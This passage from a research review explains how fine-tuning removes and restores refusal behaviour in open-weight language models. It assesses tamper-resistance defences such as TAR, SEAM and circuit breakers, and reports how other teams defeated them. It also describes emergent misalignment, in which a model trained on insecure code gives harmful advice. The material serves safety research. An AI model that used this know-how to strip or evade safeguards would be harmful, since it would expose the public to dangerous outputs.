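Safety behaviour usually lasted better when the safety data was less similar to the later training data. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 with 5,000 safety examples, later training on chat summaries led to 80.3% harmful answers with the similar set and 70.0% with the dissimilar one. The gap was 5 points for the smaller model trained on Alpaca. However, with 5,000 safety examples and the harmful dataset, the smaller model did slightly worse with the dissimilar set. The researchers suggest that similar safety data ties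 refusal to a narrow range of inputs, which the later training then overwrites. A developer releasing open weights can't make much use of this because it doesn't know what people will train the model on, but a fine-tuning service can look at the customer's data first and choose among several base models.

Similarity tends to have the opposite effect when the safety data is mixed into the later fine-tuning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested an existing method that rewrites safety examples in the format and style of the task. Rewriting the Aegis examples this way lowered average attack success from 13.8% to 9.6% for Qwen2.5 and from 37.8% to 30.1% for Mistral. The model is trained on the refusals and the task together, so matching their formats may help it learn to refuse harmful requests even when they are written in the task's style.

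### Who has to agree to it

Mixing safety data into fine-tuning works only if whoever runs the training wants to do it or is made to. A company adapting a model for its own customers can cheaply add a few hundred well-chosen refusals. A fine-tuning service can add them to every upload, whatever the customer intended, if it will pay for the extra computation. Someone removing refusals from an open-weight model will leave the safety examples out.

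## Why small datasets work in both directions

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on one example of a refusal can restore them. Neither dataset is big enough to teach a model much. Pretraining has already supplied the knowledge needed to answer a harmful question, along with many examples of people declining to do things, so both kinds of fine-tuning mostly change which of the two responses the model gives. Researchers have offered several more specific explanations, which differ on whether removal and restoration should take the same amount of data.

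### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On the 330 harmful prompts from the 2023 fine-tuning study, the 7B chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An answer that starts this way seldom turns harmful, even in a model with no safety training. Forcing the purely pretrained Llama 2 to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for the pretrained Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

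Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more likely. If $h$ is a harmful answer to prompt $x$ and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If the first factor is zero, the whole answer is impossible, even if the second factor is still 1. Current models seem to be close to this extreme. On harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of safe and purely pretrained models differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

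Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to its data. People don't write demonstrations that start to help and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning never produces the harmful continuation that the reward would penalise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the cause is gradients, which weaken at later positions because early tokens influence every later prediction. In one experiment, they penalised the tokens that a pretrained model favoured more than its safe version did. This cut the success rate of an attack that supplies the first four tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Preferences left over from pretraining evidently matter, though the experiment doesn't show that they remained because of weak gradients. Shallowness can be avoided. *Curriculum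 Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

The shallowness of safety behaviour would explain why fine-tuning removes it so quickly. As Llama 2 trained on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the opening tokens, where the safe model's predictions differed most from the training data.

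To test whether those tokens matter, Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated the attack with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes for later ones. The attack succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. With the weak penalty at every position, it succeeded 86.2% of the time, so the protection came from limiting changes to the opening tokens. The protection also depended on raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Without that step, the attack succeeded 29.1% of the time.

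Shallowness can't be the whole explanation, however. After further training on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, Llama 2 gave harmful content only 4.5% of the time when the first 40 tokens of its answer were supplied. Training this model on the 100 harmful examples still raised its attack success rate to 55.2%.

The same idea may explain some of the damage from ordinary data. Safe models often open harmless answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while examples for a narrow task usually begin with the answer itself. Training on these examples produces large gradients at the opening tokens, which may also disturb refusals. When Llama 2 was trained on a database task, its attack success rate reached 13.6% in the first ten steps and only 14.9% after more than 600. Raising the learning rate gradually kept the attack success rate to 3.3%.

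If safety depends only on a response's opening words, removing and restoring it should both take little data, with no reason to expect one to need less than the other. Removal has to make the model likely to open with compliance, and restoration has to make it likely to open with a refusal. Training safety into a model for the first time should also take little data, since even a model that has only been pretrained usually continues safely after an apology.

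This shallowness affects what the model writes but may not affect its ability to detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations separate harmful from harmless content more clearly as an answer gets longer. The separation is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A model can therefore keep writing a harmful answer even when its activations clearly distinguish that answer from harmless content.

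### Low-rank safety gradients

Zhang, He and colleagues explain their one-example repair by the structure of the gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each with a single pattern across its rows and columns. The sizes of the pieces are the matrix's singular values. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

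The singular values here are 3 and 1. Their squares, 9 and 1, add up to 10, which is also the sum of the squared entries of the original matrix. Engineers call this sum the energy, and the first piece holds 90% of it. A matrix is approximately low-rank if a few pieces hold nearly all of its energy.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 largest components of the safety gradient accounted for 92% of its energy, although the matrices involved have a thousand or more singular values. In the three other open-weight models, the share was between 86% and 95%.

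One refusal can stand in for many only if different refusals push the weights in similar directions. Zhang, He and colleagues compared the main directions from a single broadly worded refusal with those from the average gradient over their candidate set. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model and the refusal, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Moving a damaged model's weights along about 20 of these directions restored its safety to the original level.

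Some of this concentration would appear whatever the subject of the text. A weight matrix's gradient is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so a short text can't produce many nonzero singular values. Guo and colleagues compared refusals with science questions in Llama 3.1, using the related Fisher measure described below. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Both figures are high, and the gap between them is not surprising, because refusals resemble each other more than answers about science do.

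#### The convergence theorem

Zhang, He and colleagues also prove a theorem about the speed of repair. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the training loss at weights $\theta$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest possible value. At each step, training subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the weights. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Near every point that training visits, some matrix $H$ bounds the curvature of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is at most $\ell$, and its effective rank, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most $r$. Eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.2.
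- The gradient can't be small while the loss is still far above its minimum. In symbols, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*)$ for some $\mu > 0$. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

If $\eta$ is at most $1/(\ell r)$, each step closes at least a fraction $\mu\eta$ of the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum. With the largest such $\eta$, the number of steps needed to bring the gap below $\varepsilon$ is

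$$t = O\!\left(r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The number of weights in the model doesn't appear in the formula. The initial loss appears only inside a logarithm, which fits the finding that Llama 2 recovered within ten passes whether it had trained on 10 harmful examples or 1,000.

The theorem is about the number of training steps, not the number of examples, so it does not prove that one example is enough. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on whatever data the repair uses. If that data is one refusal, the theorem implies that the model will soon give that refusal to that question, but the model might still comply with the 330 requests in the test. The same theorem would cover training on one harmful answer, or one recipe, if the loss met the assumptions.

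The assumptions are also hard to check. Zhang, He and colleagues base their curvature assumption on the singular values of gradients, which are not the same thing as curvature, and take the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition from earlier work.

The proof doesn't need low rank. Once $\ell$ bounds the largest eigenvalue, a standard argument gives the same formula without the factor $r$. Because $r$ is at least 1, including it can only weaken the guarantee. Fast convergence is therefore not evidence for the low-rank explanation. Support for that explanation has to come from the measured overlap and the direct edits to the weights.

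That evidence makes it unsurprising that a small dataset can restore safety behaviour. It gives no clear reason why removal should need a different amount of data, since Zhang, He and colleagues report that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. If so, one well-chosen harmful example might be enough to remove refusal, but they did not test this, as they searched only for the best refusal example.

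### Output routing

Guo and colleagues focus more on where in the model the change happens. They argue that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and that safety training connects these to refusal near the output. Fine-tuning on ordinary data then disturbs this connection but leaves most of the representations intact.

Part of their evidence uses Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's probabilities are to small changes in its weights. For a prompt $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$, let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. The version they use is

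$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

A small change $\delta$ in the weights shifts the log-probability of target $i$ by about $g_i \cdot \delta$, and the average square of that shift is $\delta^{\top} F \delta$. The largest eigenvalue of $F$, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness, is this average for a weight change of length 1 in the most sensitive direction.

They measured sharpness for refusals to 100 harmful prompts, before and after fine-tuning a safe model on 100 ordinary examples. Sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that produces the output of the last layer's feed-forward block. In the model they had trained on science questions, sharpness for the correct answers rose only 1.2-fold after the same fine-tuning. Sharpness is a squared quantity, so the same small change in the worst direction had about 3.3 times its earlier effect on refusals and 1.1 times its earlier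 effect on science answers.

This evidence is correlational, and causation could run in the other direction. The gradient of a log-probability tends to be small when the probability is close to 1 and larger when it is not. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore have greater sharpness on refusals, whatever made it stop. This effect alone wouldn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones.

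The logit lens, a second correlational measurement, applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to get a provisional prediction of the next token at each layer. In the damaged model, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant tokens rose earlier and went higher. Information that favours refusal had survived, but the logit lens doesn't show that the model uses it.

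For causal evidence, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the safe and the damaged model on the same harmful prompt and copied the safe model's activations at one layer into the damaged model, at the position that predicts the first token of the answer. They measured the refusal margin, the score of the strongest refusal token minus the score of the strongest compliant one. Copying the last layer's activations closed 96.9% of the gap in margin between the two models. Copying the damaged model's activations into the safe model turned the safe model's margin negative.

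A figure near 100%, such as the 96.9% here, was almost certain because only a normalisation and a conversion into token scores follow the last layer, so copying that layer's activations comes close to copying the output. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying their activations restored less, which suggests that the damaged model's later layers overrode the signal, although those layers also took input from other positions, which the researchers had not patched.

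The experiment in which a fixed apology restored many refusals is also an intervention, and it is more convincing because it tested whole answers. But its result is equally consistent with shallow alignment, since models that have only been pretrained also become safer when their answers begin with an apology.

If the damage is limited to a connection near the output, a few refusals should be enough to repair it. Routing could also explain why removing refusal took 100 ordinary examples and restoring it took ten refusals, since refusals train the connection directly while ordinary answers disturb it incidentally. It doesn't predict which direction would need fewer examples if both datasets targeted the connection equally well.

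#### Refusing may be harder to assemble

There is some evidence that refusal is easier to switch off than on inside the network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, gave Qwen2.5 7B questions with two possible answers, A and B, and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying activations at a single token position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time. Copying one position from the refusing run into the answering run never produced an explicit refusal, but copying three positions did so 84% of the time.

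Copying one position was enough in both directions when the competing instruction was to give the wrong letter rather than to refuse. The imbalance therefore does not occur with every pair of conflicting instructions. But part of the contrast may arise because a refusal is a sentence, while the wrong answer is a single letter.

These experiments also show the limits of arguments based on low rank. Depending on the layer, 84% to 89% of the energy in the difference between answering and refusing lay along one shared direction. But adding that direction to a run in which the model answered did not reliably produce a coherent refusal, and adding or removing it had little effect in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5.

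Training differs from editing activations, though, because one gradient step changes weights that the model uses at every position. A change that requires editing activations at three positions therefore does not necessarily require three times as many training examples. The main experiments also used a model following an instruction to withhold a harmless answer, although Liu and colleagues found a similar imbalance with harmful prompts.

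### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have a property they call elasticity. A model behaves like a spring, in that further fine-tuning tends to return it to the behaviour it learned from its enormous pretraining dataset. If so, removing and restoring safety behaviour should take different amounts of data.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text a high probability can also encode it in few bits. The ideal code length for tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is

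$$-\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log_2 p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}),$$

which is the training loss in different units. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them all with one code of limited size, and the code will suit the largest dataset best.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety data and $D_3$ a still smaller set from later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues define a score $\gamma_i$ that rises as the model's compression of $D_i$ gets worse, and prove that both scores rise as $D_3$ grows, with

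$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of safety data, $k$ is 1,000. Later fine-tuning would then worsen the fit to the safety data roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

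This result applies to an idealised model. The proof assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. The theorem concerns how well a model fits whole datasets, so it does not show how many examples are needed to remove refusal.

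#### Experiments on elasticity

In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama models and saved copies at three points along the way. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and others substantial (0.1666 against 0.2346). This doesn't establish that going backwards needs fewer examples, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and earlier copies may write more predictable text.

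The researchers also tested for an effect they call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but then deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used positive and negative film reviews instead. It was stronger in larger models, and in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, that were pretrained on more data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this explanation, describing deeper alignment as a larger displacement that creates a stronger restoring force.

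In the experiments that added safety data before fine-tuning, models given larger safety sets were generally safer after fine-tuning than models given smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with rebound.

The small amount of data needed to restore safety is a bigger problem for elasticity. An elastic model should return only as far as its pretrained behaviour. The purely pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 prompts, and harmful fine-tuning raised the chat version's attack success rate to 95.2%. Elasticity could explain a fall from there towards 68.6%, but training on a single refusal cut the rate to 0%. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to account for the gap of nearly 70 points between the pretrained and restored models.

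#### A force in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an alternative in which the model can rebound from either extreme. They follow the probability that a model gives a safe answer and split its change under supervised fine-tuning into two parts. A driving force comes from the training data, and a rebound force comes from the model's own current predictions. In the simplest case, where learning about one token doesn't affect any other, the rebound force at a given position is

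$$-\pi^+ c^+ + \pi^- c^-.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities that the answer will turn out safe or unsafe. The numbers $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the sums of squared next-token probabilities in each case. They measure how narrow the model's choice of next token is, and equal 1 if the model always picks the same token.

Suppose both are 0.5. When the probability of a safe answer is 90%, the force is $-0.45 + 0.05 = -0.40$, towards unsafe answers. When it is 10%, the force is $+0.40$, towards safe answers. The two forces are equal in size, and the formula has no term for pretraining data.

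The forces in the two directions become unequal if one kind of answer is more uniform than the other. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so $c^+$ might be 0.8 and $c^-$ only 0.2. The force is then $-0.70$ when the probability of a safe answer is 90%, and only $+0.10$ when it is 10%. Uniform refusals could therefore make safety easier to lose than to regain, even without a pull towards pretraining. These values are only illustrative, but Huang, Chen and Dong found that rebound varied with the diversity of the fine-tuning data roughly as the theory predicts.

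The researchers also predict that restoring safety behaviour will be faster than first training it. Earlier safety training changes the model's distributions over safe and unsafe answers, and some of that change survives later fine-tuning even when the model has largely stopped refusing. New safety data then have a stronger effect than they had the first time. The researchers call this rehearsal priming and observed it for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. Their derivation assumes that the effect of training on one example on the model's output for another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, which is most plausible for short runs.

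### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most results fit more than one explanation because they start from models that already had safety training. A better test would also include a model that never had any. Researchers could take one pretrained model and train two copies to follow instructions, including safety data for only one. They would then remove the safety behaviour from the safety-trained copy until both copies complied with the same share of harmful requests. Finally, they would train both on identical sets of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 refusals, using many random seeds.

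They could repeat this with checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, using the same safety data each time, and measure removal as well. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation implies.

| Explanation | Restoration compared with installation | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | About equal, both cheap | None expected |
| Low-rank gradients | About equal, if refusal gradients are as concentrated in the model that was never safe | None expected |
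| Output routing | Restoration cheaper, because the connection partly survives | None expected |
| Elasticity | About equal, because both models are close to their pretrained behaviour | Removal becomes cheaper relative to restoration |
| Rehearsal priming | Restoration cheaper | None expected |

Restoring refusal may take fewer examples than installing it. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples to install refusal, while other researchers have restored it with between one and 50. But the models differed, and the ordinary data that Bianchi and colleagues mixed in would have diluted the effect of the refusals.

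The most direct test of elasticity would vary the pretraining behaviour that the model is supposed to return to. Researchers could pretrain one small model on text in which harmful questions are usually refused and another on text in which they are usually answered, then give both the same safety training. If elasticity is the main cause, removing the safety behaviour should take many more harmful examples in the first model, whereas a few should be enough in both if the main cause is a fragile connection near the output.

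## Post-training defences against removal

The developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone who fine-tunes it mix in safety data, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Several research groups have tried to train finished models so that their safeguards survive fine-tuning. The results look much better in these groups' own tests than in tests by others.

### Measuring tamper resistance

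Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard withstands before it fails. To measure it, researchers fine-tune the protected model and stop at intervals to test its safety and general ability. For an attack $a$, meaning one particular choice of data, method and settings, let $S_a(t)$ be the safety score after $t$ gradient steps and $U_a(t)$ the ability score. The attack succeeds at step

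$$t_a = \min\{\,t : S_a(t) \le s,\; U_a(t) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(0)\,\},$$

where $s$ is the safety score that counts as failure and $\delta$ is again the limit on lost ability. This is the data cost of removal counted in steps instead of examples. An attack of 500 steps with eight examples in each processes 4,000 examples, possibly with repeats.

A single test at the end of an attack doesn't show how much training it took to break the model. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) give the example of one model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing and another that fails at step 50. Both get the same score at step 500, although the first took eight times as much training to break. They also found that a model's scores can recover temporarily during an attack. An attacker can save copies of the model throughout the attack and keep the most useful one, so the lowest safety score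 may matter more than the last.

Each attack produces its own curve, and someone who holds the weights can choose which attack to run. The tamper resistance of an open-weight model is therefore the smallest $t_a$ over all the attacks that person could run. Researchers can try only some of these attacks, so the smallest $t_a$ they find is an upper limit on the model's tamper resistance. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools.

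### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) prepares a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeat these steps:

1. Copy the current weights and run a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps on the copy.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become. To protect refusal, they use the DPO loss, which is low if the attacked copy still prefers refusing to complying.
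3. Compute the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights, but use it to update the weights from before the attack. The exact gradient would have to pass back through the whole simulated attack, which may not be feasible.
4. In the same update, train on harmless text and penalise changes to the model's internal activations on that text, to preserve general ability.

For weights $\theta$, the procedure approximately minimises

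$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the attacked copy, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the loss from step 2, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss from step 4, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative weight.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to stop Llama 3 8B from answering multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They first tried maximising the simulated attacker's training loss, but this disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens worked better and eventually impeded the attack throughout.

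According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, the first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The revised version claims hundreds, and its attacks run for 500 steps by default. Averaged over 26 attacks, the protected model answered 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for random guessing. However, the protection reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, even before any attack.

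TAR did much less to protect refusal. In its developers' tests, the protected model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests after five fine-tuning attacks, against 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

### SEAM

SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. In terms of the definition above, it tries to push ability below the floor before the attack succeeds. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this by controlling the relation between two gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. A step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the loss on harmless answers by approximately

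$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative and the model gets better at harmless tasks too. If they point in opposing directions, it is positive, and every step towards compliance damages the model's other abilities.

To create that opposition, SEAM minimises

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos(g_h, g_b).$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage in the process. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ trains the model to refuse the same questions, which the researchers found preserved general ability better than training on harmless examples. Changing the angle between two gradients normally requires second derivatives, which take too much computation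 for a large model. SEAM estimates the effect of the second derivatives by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

The protective training takes only 500 steps. It uses 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, GPT-4o's refusals to the same questions, and 4,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks left the protected models with very little harmful behaviour and that strong attacks made them collapse. They describe an attack's strength by its learning rate and amount of harmful data, so their main claim can't be compared with TAR's number of steps.

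Kuo and colleagues got past two safeguards, SEAM and TAR, without any fine-tuning. SEAM's trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Both defences also leave much of the harmful knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep it out. Even when the trap works, the attacker loses only the computing time for one run and can start again from the downloaded weights.

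### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking acts on a model's activations as it produces harmful text. If safety training mainly affects the opening words of an answer, an attacker who gets past them can obtain the rest. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore train the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble those it had before this training. Ideally, a harmful answer then breaks down partway through, whatever prompt started it.

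They use a set of harmful texts, $x_s$, and a set of ordinary conversations and refusals, $x_r$. A model that refuses reliably may not produce the activations they want to change, so they delete the harmful questions and feed it the harmful answers alone. If $r_0$ stands for the original model's activations and $r$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(r_0(x_s), r(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert r_0(x_r) - r(x_r)\rVert.$$

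The first term of the loss falls to zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The second penalises changes to the activations on ordinary text. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

Circuit breaking lowered Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The attacks altered the prompt, supplied the start of the answer or interfered with the model's activations. None trained the model further, so the paper doesn't report how many fine-tuning steps circuit breaking withstands.

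Tamirisa and colleagues tested a circuit-breaking version of Llama 3 8B against their five fine-tuning attacks. After fine-tuning, its attack success rate averaged 84.8%, higher than the ordinary model's 72.5%. Strong protection against jailbreaks is evidently a poor indicator of tamper resistance.

### How small changes altered the verdict

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions look like random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so they missed the failures that appeared when Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour,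 so RepNoise had not erased the underlying information.

A later evaluation of TAR repeated three of the developers' own attacks on the biosecurity version, with five random seeds each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to only about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five seeds exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The developers' figures were reproducible, since they fell within the range of the new results, but they understated what an attacker could achieve with a few more tries.

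The attacks also became more consistent when Qi, Wei and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public library, or slightly changed the learning-rate schedule. TAR's protection seemed to rely on making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and ordinary adjustments can fix that instability.

Changing the test format made the defence look weaker even without an attack. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers. The developers separately released a second version after finding that biology texts had contaminated the data meant to preserve general ability. That version passed the chat-format test but often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

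It had other side effects too, as the table shows.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers, the 330 prompts from 2023 | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A developer who looked only at MMLU would see a loss of about 11 points and miss the near-total loss of mathematical ability. The last two rows are particularly concerning for a safety method, because the model became more willing to comply with other harmful requests as it learned not to answer questions about biological weapons.

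The original paper's averages also hid a weakness in TAR. The paper's biosecurity result was a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. Both teams found that LoRA fine-tuning defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. For example, if those two attacks raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be only about 28%.

### Newer benchmarks

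TamperTest puts the whole curve into one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tune each model for 500 steps on each of four attack datasets, or mixtures of them, and test it every 100 steps. Safety is the error rate on biosecurity questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral is, in effect, the average product of the two:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

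Multiplying the scores at each step keeps a model from scoring well if it is capable early in the attack but becomes safe only after it stops working. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
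| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during safety training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. The defended model's lead of 0.005 over the undefended Llama is weak evidence that the defence helps, because halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022 and the two models come from different generations of Llama.

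TAR came last because its capability averaged only 0.144, despite an average safety score of 0.917. That safety score is also suspicious, because it represents an error rate of nearly 92% on four-option questions, where random guessing gives 75%. This suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

The TRI is a better summary than an end point, but it doesn't isolate the strength of a safeguard, so the separate curves are more informative than the ranking. A model that answers 50% of biosecurity questions and 60% of general questions correctly throughout the attack scores 0.30, slightly above the circuit-breaking model, even though it has no safeguard to lose. The product also gives a lower score to defences such as SEAM, which are designed to make a model's ability collapse during an attack.

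Hossain and colleagues tested refusal directly in TamperBench and searched for effective attack settings. The publicly released TAR model's worst StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama 3's, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean more harmful responses. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability.

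Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. One defence, Booster, looks for weights that are hard to change through harmful fine-tuning. With well-chosen settings, it lowered Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score for the base version of Llama 3 8B fell only to 0.41. After the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it would do little to stop someone deliberately trying to remove the model's refusals.

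Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other teams tested them.

### PEARL

A newer method has given more durable results on a related problem. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a fault that a developer has already noticed and keep it from returning. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used to produce emergent misalignment. GPT-4o-mini then rated 29.5% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned. When a user said they were bored, for instance, the model might suggest taking expired medication.

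The repairs used 500 safety prompts with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these cut the rate of misaligned answers to 3.8%. Training the repaired model on the insecure code again raised the rate to 14.8% after 18,000 examples, or three passes through the original data.

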